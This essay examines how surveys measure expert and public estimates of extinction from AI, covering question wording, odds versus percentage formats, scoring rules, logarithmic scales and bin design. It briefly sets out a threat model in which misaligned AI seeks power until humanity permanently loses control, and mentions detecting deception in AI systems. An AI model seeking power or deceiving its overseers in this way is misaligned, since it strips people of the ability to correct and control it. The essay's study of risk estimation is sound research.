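The median is more robust. If a tenth of the answers were removed, all from above the median, the new median would be the old 45th percentile. According to AI Impacts, the 45th percentile across its extinction questions in 2023 was still 5%.

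A follow-up question can show whether people who answer 50% think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are just unsure. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, included this question for people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75, and many were unsure. A survey on AI could include it for everyone who answers 50%, which would take each of them a few seconds.

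### Whether finer numbers carry information

The best evidence against offering only a few broad categories, even when people round this much, comes from forecasts about world politics. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament whose questions had since resolved. They rounded the forecasts into categories like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the original and rounded numbers.

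Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, even when the researchers excluded extreme probabilities and short time horizons. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy. The finer distinctions therefore carried information, even though any one of them might have looked arbitrary.

The usual measure of accuracy in such tournaments is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events happen with frequency p and a forecaster reports q, the error adds an average penalty of (q − p)². Reporting 10% for events that happen 5% of the time adds only 0.0025, although the forecast implies twice as many disasters as occur.

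The forecasters in the tournament answered many questions and could learn from the outcomes, but nobody has had feedback on an estimate of human extinction. The result therefore does not show that an AI researcher who types 7% knows more than one who types 5%, though it is a reason to let respondents type 7% and to keep that number in the data.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 it randomly assigned each respondent one of three wordings.

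| Wording | Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Loss of control | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Hundred-year | Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

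Advances in AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, including a war or an engineered pandemic in which AI systems do exactly what people tell them to. Loss of control is only one of these ways, so a catastrophe caused by it should be no more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. But the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities.

The 3.2-point difference between the means has a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The means were in the same order in 2022, at 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for the general wording, although each was based on only about 150 answers.

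The doubling of the median overstates the difference between the wordings. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the wording. The 51.4% must be for the loss-of-control wording, because no other wording had a median of 10%. If ten of its 661 respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%.

Each researcher saw only one wording, so none of them contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes the groups comparable. If the groups understood the questions in the same way, the gap between the means, taken at face value, implies that at least 3% of researchers would have given the narrower event a higher probability than the broader one had they answered both. This is the minimum because one person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points. The true share could be much larger, but it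 can't be determined from separate groups' answers.

Psychologists have seen this pattern with other topics. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned as many. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any flood that fit its question would also fit the first group's. Naming a specific cause makes an event easier to imagine, and the phrase "inability to control" may do the same for an AI catastrophe.

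Another possible explanation is that a question about "future advanced AI systems" leads people to assume that such systems will exist, while the general wording leaves room for AI progress to stall. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced systems ever arrive, and that they could end humanity only through loss of control. She could answer 10% to the loss-of-control question, assuming that the systems will exist, and 5% to the general one without contradicting herself. Telling both groups whether to assume that advanced AI will exist would show which explanation is right.

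The hundred-year wording is also narrower than the general one, and its mean is lower, as expected. The difference is 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The equal medians don't show that researchers expect all of the danger to fall within a century, because a modest drop in probability can disappear when people round to 5%.

AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that because the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance within 100 years, the median for all time must also be at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, but the group that answered that question directly gave a median of 5%. The inference is sound only if people's answers are coherent across the wordings, which the loss-of-control result puts in doubt.

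Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The average for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the averages in the table. That question assumed that HLMI would exist, which should have raised the figure if anything. Two differences could help explain the gap: some respondents may not count permanent disempowerment as extremely bad, and dividing 100% among several options is a different task from typing one number. Because the same researchers answered both questions, analysts could check each person's answers for contradictions.

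Portfolio reports that in the fourth survey, the median for the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A modest rise in concern would produce this pattern if many people choose either 5% or 10%. Across all three wordings, the mean of 1,489 answers was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. Portfolio does not report results for the other two wordings separately, so it is unclear whether the loss-of-control wording still gets higher answers.

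### Surveys of people close to AI safety

Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, sent his 2021 survey to about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. Unlike AI Impacts, he put alignment failure itself as a probability. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for either of two reasons:

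- Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research (median 20%, mean about 30%).
- AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended (median 30%, mean about 40%).

Bensinger suggested judging what counts as "enough" research by imagining a world in which ten thousand top researchers work on the problem for two hundred years before advanced AI arrives. The gap between the answers to the two questions should then measure how much risk would remain after an enormous research effort. One respondent answered 20% and 90% because they thought success would need much more than technical research. Another gave similar answers and pointed out that a civilisation willing to wait for so much research would also be willing to build AI more slowly.

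The comments show that how a respondent interprets a question can change the answer much more than rounding does. One respondent answered 50% to the question about intentions, counting futures that disappoint because advanced AI never arrives, but added that the answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading. Another refused to give single numbers and entered ranges of 10–50% and 10–90%, which Bensinger had to leave off his chart.

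His results also show how heaping affects thresholds. Before the survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. Only 11 of 19 (58%) did, but at least two of the others typed exactly 10%. A threshold of "at least 10%" would therefore have raised the share to 68% or more.

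In the more recent survey, from February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

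These figures are much higher than those of the AI researchers, but the questions asked about different events. The summit question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, and it left out the requirement that disempowerment be as severe as extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10% and most of the risk on disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have also already decided that the risk deserves their attention, as have most people in Bensinger's sample. The surveys show what people in the field believe, but not how far an outsider should trust them.

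### Mood or belief

Some researchers think these percentages express a mood, such as alarm or optimism, rather than a probability that respondents actually have in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two critics of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

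Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof. A 10% chance of extinction is hard to disprove because humanity would probably survive even if the estimate were correct.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk that superintelligence could kill humans, but called a 10% chance within a decade not unreasonable (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He seems to use 10% to mean that the danger is too large to ignore. The figure may also be becoming a convention, since it was again the median answer when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence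 at 10%* (2026) put the general question to 241 models.

AI Impacts agrees that the answers are guesses and should count only as rough estimates, but argues that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway. A government that speeds up or restrains a technology is guessing at its benefits and harms. When there is no trustworthy model, AI Impacts prefers the guesses of many well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. It adds that even uncertain answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

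The last point is convincing, and it holds even if the numbers reflect a mood, because widespread alarm among AI researchers would itself be news. The case for using the numbers as probabilities is weaker. Researchers who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts cites this as evidence that the result was not produced by researchers already worried about AI. But the medians could also match because 5% is simply a natural way to say "unlikely, but possible".

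Van Erven's complaint about missing mechanisms suggests naming one in the question, but the loss-of-control wording already does so, at least in outline, and it drew higher answers. Asking for reasons may work better. AI Impacts already asks a random subset of its respondents open-ended follow-up questions. Survey designers could ask each respondent what discovery would halve their probability and what would double it. If someone answers 10% and explains that a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems would lower it to 5%, critics can examine that claim.

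## Handling very small and very large probabilities

Some critics suspect that people who type "5%" may mean a far smaller probability. They can cite an experiment in which the median answer from a group of college graduates was several hundred thousand times lower when they gave odds instead of percentages.

### The "1 in X" experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates some of its tournament questions. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. On this evidence, the public's estimates are close to those of the tournament's experts, whose medians were 6% and 3%, and higher than those of the superforecasters, whose medians were 1% and 0.38%.

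In a follow-up survey, the institute put the questions to the same sample in another way. Participants first saw ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including these:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000: a person dies from lightning at some point in their life
- 1 in 10 million: a random newborn becomes a US president

They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

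| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance amounts to about 530. A government could reasonably reorganise its budget around the first figure and ignore the second.

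The relative size of the two risks hardly changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large either number should be.

The lower answers aren't obviously better. Spread over nearly eighty years, 1 in 15 million is about one in 1.2 billion a year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of roughly one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. Such an impact might not kill everyone, but an answer this low still allows very little risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI combined.

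The higher answers may also be unreliable. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, explains that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when a question draws attention to them. Public estimates also vary between surveys. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% but the median was about 15%, far above the college graduates' 2%.

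### Separating the odds from the examples

In the follow-up, unlike the original survey, participants answered in odds and saw the ten examples. They had also met the subject before, because the follow-up came later. The medians don't show how much each difference contributed.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One expected the odds format to lower answers even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages used for elections and other open contests. To this reader, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction feels high, while the equivalent 0.1% feels low. Another suspected that the rare examples were the main cause, and proposed showing some people the same examples as percentages and others a list of odds with nothing rarer than 1 in 100.

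Adding groups that see no examples gives a design with six cells. The institute's two surveys cover only two of them.

| | No examples | Common examples, down to 1 in 100 | Rare examples, down to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Original survey | New group | New group |
| "1 in X" | New group | New group | Follow-up |

Each respondent should see one randomly chosen cell, and all six groups should answer at the same time. In the percentage row, the lightning example would appear as 0.0003% and the newborn president example as 0.00001%, so the answer box would have to accept five decimal places.

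Suppose that, without examples, the median is 5% in the group answering in percentages and 1 in 2,000 in the group answering as "1 in X". The format would then account for a hundredfold drop. If examples of rare events lower the "1 in X" median to 1 in 15 million, they account for a further factor of 7,500. The group that sees these examples and answers in percentages tests whether they have the same proportional effect in that format, in which case its median should be about 1 in 150,000.

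This design would identify the cause but not which answer is better. To find that out, the survey could show each person their answer in the other format and ask whether they stand by it. Someone who typed 5% would see "1 in 20" beside the lightning example, and someone who wrote 1 in 15 million would see 0.000007%. If most people in both groups moved towards the same value, that value would be better evidence of what they believe than either original answer.

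### Would experts change their answers?

The size of the effect surprised the Forecasting Research Institute. An employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, said the team had thought about framing when it designed the tournament but had given little time to this kind. The employee expects a weaker effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are better at working with probabilities than the public.

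A weaker effect could still be very large. A critic in the same discussion imagined that asking for odds might lower the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. The median probability of extinction from AI would then fall from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for the experts and from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for the superforecasters, and the disagreement between the two groups would almost disappear.

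Grace and colleagues concede that a similar effect "might apply at some scale" to the AI researchers they surveyed, though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think its results are mostly safe.

The range of answers is one reason to doubt that "5%" is a clumsy way of writing a minuscule number. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%. It would be odd if those answers were all clumsy too, and just as odd if many researchers truly held beliefs above 10% but hardly any held beliefs near 5%. The college graduates' results are compatible with this argument because medians reveal little about individuals. In principle, almost everyone who answered above 5% could have kept the same view in the follow-up while the rest moved to tiny numbers. The institute would have to compare each person's two answers to find out.

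AI Impacts also points to researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They have had more chances to come across other rare events and reconsider, yet their answers are similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. This evidence is weaker because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and they may do so for years without comparing its risks with those of rare events such as lightning strikes.

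AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect when it wrote its FAQ, and it notes that even if the effect is real and widespread, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. Both points are fair, but neither adds support for the researchers' 5%. Even a tenfold effect, far smaller than the one in the experiment, would reduce that figure to 0.5%.

Morris describes the institute's plans to test whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when judging very small probabilities, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, acknowledges that even skilled forecasters are limited in anticipating rare or unprecedented events. The graduates' result is a good reason to put both formats to experts,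 but nobody can use it to correct answers that experts have already given.

### Why scoring gives little discipline

Forecasting tournaments normally rely on scores to make people careful, but when probabilities are very small, a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and receive almost no penalty.

For a true probability p and an answer q, the expected Brier loss is (q − p)². The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and its expected loss is

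p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| True probability | Answer | Expected Brier loss | Expected log-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for answering 1% when the true probability is 1 in 100,000 is a hundredth of the penalty for answering 60% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster who wants to win would therefore do better to spend time on the second question. The log score narrows this gap, and its penalty for answering 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is 1% is about six times the penalty for the opposite mistake.

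This is one reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the log score for such tournaments. Their version of the Brier score doubles every loss in the table, which makes no practical difference. They also point out that a forecaster can recover from the worst possible Brier score, but one who calls an event impossible receives a log score of minus infinity if it happens.

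These losses are averages, so they only show up over many outcomes. If a forecaster correctly assigns 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, there is still about a 5% chance that none of them happens. So it takes roughly 300 comparable questions to cast real doubt on an answer of 1%, and roughly three million for an answer of one in a million.

The problem is worse for extinction, because forecasters can be scored only if it has not happened. Under either rule, anyone alive in 2101 will get the best score by having answered 0%. The infinite penalty for that answer could never be imposed, because it applies only if everyone is dead.

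Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which rewards two teams of skilled forecasters for predicting each other's median answer, something organisers can check within days. They admit that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception, and a format effect would be one example. If answering in percentages leads both teams to say 1% when they would otherwise say one in a million, each will predict the other's answer correctly and be rewarded for it.

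Some people would penalise underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, since ignoring a real threat is the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reject this because they want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how cautious to be. They argue that if politicians ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the politicians rather than change the forecasts.

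### Logarithmic scales and "1 in X" boxes

The response format matters a lot because scores can't correct a careless answer. On a linear scale from 0% to 100%, all probabilities below 1% share a hundredth of the length, whereas a logarithmic scale gives each tenfold change in probability the same space.

Woloshin and colleagues (2000) combined linear and logarithmic scales in *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*. Their scale for health risks shows ordinary percentages along most of its length. At the low end, a drawing of a magnifying glass contains a logarithmic section that spreads out the values between 0% and 1%. Respondents can ignore the magnified part if they don't need it.

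The middle of a fully logarithmic scale from 100% down to 1 in 10 million is about 1 in 3,000, whereas the middle of an ordinary linear scale is 50%. People who are unsure and mark a point near the middle would therefore give answers about 1,600 times apart depending on the scale. A log-odds scale avoids this by keeping 50% in the centre, and it gives very small and very large probabilities equal room. No logarithmic scale has a place for zero, so the survey needs a separate box for "impossible". *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven of 163 tournament participants gave zero as the probability of AI extinction.

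Writing "1 in X" requires no special scale and spares people from counting decimal places. But a slip of one zero changes the answer tenfold. The format also implies that the event is improbable, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks the event likely, such as the nine attendees of the Summit on Existential Security who answered 70% or more. Someone answering 70% would have to write "1 in 1.43".

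The format also affects how large a risk feels. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin et al., 2011) found that people saw a medical risk as larger when it was written as "1 in X" than as an equal ratio with a bigger first number, such as 1 in 200 rather than 5 in 1,000. *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota et al., 2014) re-examined the effect and found it to be smaller.

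The effect in the medical studies is consistent with the lower answers in the institute's follow-up, because the two tasks ran in opposite directions. Participants in the medical studies read a number and judged how big it felt, whereas the college graduates started with a feeling and looked for a number to match. If "1 in 1,000" feels alarming, a person who isn't alarmed will write a larger X, and so give a lower probability. However, the effect is far too small to explain a ratio of 750,000.

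### Reference events and known risks

Examples help people who have no feeling for small probabilities, but a one-sided list can bias their answers. The three examples quoted above from the institute's list range from an even chance down to 1 in 10 million, so none is more likely than not. A list should include events on both sides of any answer a reasonable respondent might give, including events more likely than not, with roughly equal steps between them.

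Coin tosses can supply such a list without borrowing the associations of lightning or lotteries.

| Number of fair tosses | All tails | At least one head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 87.5% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 99.9999% |

Even when a list is balanced, the point where it ends may influence respondents' answers. A survey can measure this influence by showing half the respondents a list that stops at ten tosses and the other half one that continues to twenty, then comparing the two groups' medians.

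Morris suggests a method that requires no numbers from respondents. They say whether the risk in question is higher or lower than a known risk, such as dying from lightning. If they answer "higher", the next comparison could be with dying in a car accident, for which one of the readers quoted above gives lifetime odds of 1 in 100. Two such answers show whether a respondent's probability is below 1 in 300,000, above 1 in 100 or in between, and further comparisons can narrow the range.

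The answers are accurate only if people know roughly how likely the comparison event is. Someone who thinks lightning kills one person in a thousand and puts extinction from AI at 1 in 10,000 will answer "lower". The survey will then record a probability below 1 in 300,000, which is far less than the person believes. Stan Pinsent, replying to Morris, proposed asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrowing it down. This is more abstract but doesn't depend on knowing about lightning. In either version, the first comparison may anchor people's answers, so the survey should vary it at random.

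Statisticians can estimate known risks, such as a person's lifetime risk of dying from lightning, by counting past deaths. Extinction would happen once, to everyone, so there are no past cases to count. A respondent can say that extinction seems less likely than death by lightning, but the precision of the lightning figure doesn't make that comparison precise.

### Splitting a claim into steps

A survey can divide an unlikely event into steps that each have a moderate probability and multiply the answers, instead of asking for a tiny number directly. Karger and colleagues (2022) recommend using tree diagrams to do this. The branches show what has to happen first, so the forecaster reaches a very small probability gradually and others can see which step they disagree with.

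Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a prominent example on alignment. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of advanced AI (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
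4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. The third claim isolates the difficulty of alignment, which a single question about catastrophe cannot do. A reader who accepts everything else but thinks alignment is easy can change its probability from 40% to 4%, which lowers the product to about 0.5%.

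Small, consistent errors in the probabilities of individual steps can greatly change their product. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, and six at 80% give 26%. Adding steps also tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to answer 98% even when one step nearly guarantees the next. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination in *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*. He wrote that at even odds for each, Trump's chances were about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles usually has a much better than even chance of clearing the fifth. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

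A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Asking about each route separately and adding the answers can make the estimate too high, because people often give a set of possibilities a lower probability than the total they assign to its parts. Karger and colleagues want forecasters to practise avoiding this pattern. Splitting an event can therefore raise or lower the answer, depending partly on whether the designer splits it into successive steps or alternative causes.

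Questions can also be split by the severity of the event. Vasco Grilo, also replying to Morris, observed that the tournament's questions covered catastrophes that kill 10% of people and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but nothing in between. With eight billion people alive, extinction by that definition means that about 99.99994% of them die. A forecaster who imagines "nearly everyone" dying may be thinking of a 99% loss, which leaves 80 million survivors. Grilo suggested asking about several levels in between and expected this to lower the extinction estimates.

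Whichever split a survey uses, it should also ask for the overall probability directly and show the respondent both results. Pinsent proposed a similar check for related risks. If someone puts extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, the survey can show them that their answers make natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk, and let them revise either number.

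### The chance that the argument is wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of each step towards a catastrophe can give an extremely small number, such as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should adopt such a number as their own probability, even if the reasoning looks sound, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is correct, and the argument may be wrong.

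Let X be the catastrophe, A the claim that the argument is sound and ¬A the claim that it is not. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens. Multiplying these gives one in a million, to which the report's own estimate adds only about one in a billion. The reader's overall probability is therefore just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

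Ord and colleagues think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though such errors can be fatal. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

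"Probing the Improbable" estimates the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For an argument that AI will not cause extinction, the theory might be an account of why trained systems adopt the goals they do, and the model a forecast of how companies will use those systems. Calculation errors are the smallest concern here, because neither the theory nor the model has a track record comparable to that of celestial mechanics.

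The same formula casts doubt on the college graduates' answers, since few people who wrote 1 in 30 million can have meant what that answer implies. A person who gives AI extinction that chance must believe that P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) is no larger than 1 in 30 million. If they allow a 1% chance that their reasons for confidence are mistaken, they must also believe that the risk in that case is at most 1 in 300,000, which makes extinction no more likely than one person's death from lightning.

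Surveys can allow for the chance that a respondent's main argument is wrong by asking for the probability of the event if the argument holds, the chance that the argument fails, and the probability of the event if it does, and then calculating the total. This is better than setting a fixed minimum, such as raising every answer below 0.1% to 0.1%, because the right minimum depends on how likely the event is if the argument fails, which differs between topics. If someone miscalculates the odds of winning a lottery, for example, the true odds are still tiny. A fixed minimum can also produce impossible totals when there are many possible outcomes, since two thousand mutually exclusive events at 0.1% each would add up to 200%.

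Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the argument gives one in a billion, there is almost no room below that figure and a great deal above. At 10%, correcting for this doubt hardly matters. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes an error in one of them less important, because both would have to fail.

### Answers near 100%

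Everything said about very small probabilities also applies, in reverse, to very large ones. A person who puts catastrophe at 99% leaves a 1 in 100 chance of a good outcome, while a person who puts it at 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance. Their answers differ by less than one percentage point, but the second person thinks a good outcome is a hundred times less likely. In log-odds, the answers are about 4.6 and 9.2, which are as far apart as 1% and 0.01%.

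The difference between a 99% and a 99.99% probability of a bad outcome affects what a person should do. A project that would double the chance of a good outcome adds a full percentage point to that chance under the first estimate and a hundredth of a point under the second. A survey that accepts only whole numbers can't record this difference accurately, because a respondent whose estimate is 99.99% has to choose between 99% and 100%.

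The same is true of people who are confident that all will go well. A developer who answers 99% when asked whether a future system will stay under control is giving a one in 100 chance of failure, which would be alarming for an aircraft or a power station. If she means 99.99%, the survey has overstated her estimate of the risk a hundredfold.

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument now lowers the answer. Suppose this developer's argument implies a 99.99% chance of success, but she thinks there is a 5% chance that it is unsound and would put success at 50% in that case. Her overall probability is 0.95 × 99.99% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 97.5%. The chance of failure rises from 0.01% to about 2.5%, a factor of 250.

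A survey can handle very small and very large probabilities in the same way by first asking which outcome is less likely, then asking for the probability of that outcome as "1 in X". Respondents then don't have to write a probability near 1 as "1 in 1.01" or as a decimal with many nines. Those who think the outcomes are equally likely can say so in the first question.

Reversing the question is also a way to test the response format when the outcome is unknown. One random half of the sample gives the probability that developers keep control of advanced AI, and the other half gives the probability that they lose it. If the format has no effect, the two medians should add up to about 100%, because subtracting every answer from 100% does the same to the median. If the medians are 90% for control and 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, the answers depend on how the question was asked, and at most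 one of the medians can reflect what the researchers believe.

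## Setting answer bins and scenarios without steering the answer

A designer who offers bins instead of a blank box has to decide what range they cover and how finely to divide it. Respondents who are unsure of their own view may take the range as a sign of what is normal. When they have to divide 100% among the bins, they may also start from equal shares and adjust too little. Either habit can move an answer by many percentage points while the person's belief stays the same.

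### The range as a hint

In a classic experiment on how answer bins affect responses, Schwarz and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, had 132 adults report their daily television viewing on one of two six-option scales. One ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". Both scales had a boundary at two and a half hours, so the answers can be compared there. On the lower scale, 16.2% of people reported watching more than that, compared with 37.5% on the higher scale. The 21-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

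Few people keep count of the hours they spend watching television. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that respondents inferred the average person's viewing from the answer options and judged themselves against it. People who saw the lower scale also gave lower estimates of the average citizen's viewing and rated television as more important in their own lives. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, those who used the lower scale ticked an option near the top, apparently concluded that they watched a lot, and were less satisfied with the variety of their leisure activities.

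The same could happen with takeoff speed. Here are two lists of options for the time between HLMI and vastly better AI:

| Position | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Under 1 month | Under 1 year |
| Second | 1–3 months | 1–5 years |
| Middle | 3–6 months | 5–20 years |
| Fourth | 6–12 months | 20–50 years |
| Highest | Over 1 year | Over 50 years |

A researcher with only a vague sense that takeoff will be "fairly fast" might tick the second option on either list. Her answer would mean at most three months on the short list and at least a year on the long one. She also has no experience of a takeoff to check her answer against, whereas television viewers can recall what they watched last night.

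The choice of percentage bands can also suggest an answer. Five equal bands put 40–60% in the middle, which an unsure respondent may take for the usual answer about extinction. If the bands were "under 0.01%", "0.01–0.1%", "0.1–1%", "1–10%" and "over 10%", the middle one would be 0.1–1%. The leisure result also suggests that a list of bands can affect answers to later questions. Someone whose answer falls in the top band may decide she is a pessimist and then ask for more safety research than she otherwise would have.

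### Equal shares for every option

People who divide 100% among several options tend to give each one close to an equal share. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the designer divides the possibilities. In one of their studies, business students estimated which school *Business Week* would rank first. One group divided 100% among Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford, Wharton and "none of the above". The other group had two options, Wharton and "Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school other than Wharton". The median probability for Wharton was 30% with six options and 60% with two. Both groups had read the same five names, so forgetting Wharton's rivals can't explain the difference.

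Fox and Clemen found the effect in five studies, for both quantities and events. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. AI researchers answering a question about AI may therefore be less affected than the public, though probably not immune.

Researchers can measure the size of the error with coin tosses, because the right answer is known. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) describes two experiments in which people estimated how often ten tosses of a fair coin would give each number of heads. They answered several times, with the possible results grouped into eleven, five or three options. Exactly five heads was always a separate option, with a true probability of 24.6%.

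| Number of options | Equal share | Mean answer, 104 adults | Mean answer, 308 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.1% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 36.2% | 32.9% |

The adults' answer nearly doubled as the number of options fell, while the students' rose by less than five points. When participants judged each of the eleven results on a separate screen, with no fixed total, the adults' mean answers added up to 345% and the students' to 165%. Separate screens made each question a choice between "this result" and "any other", which pulled the answers towards 50%.

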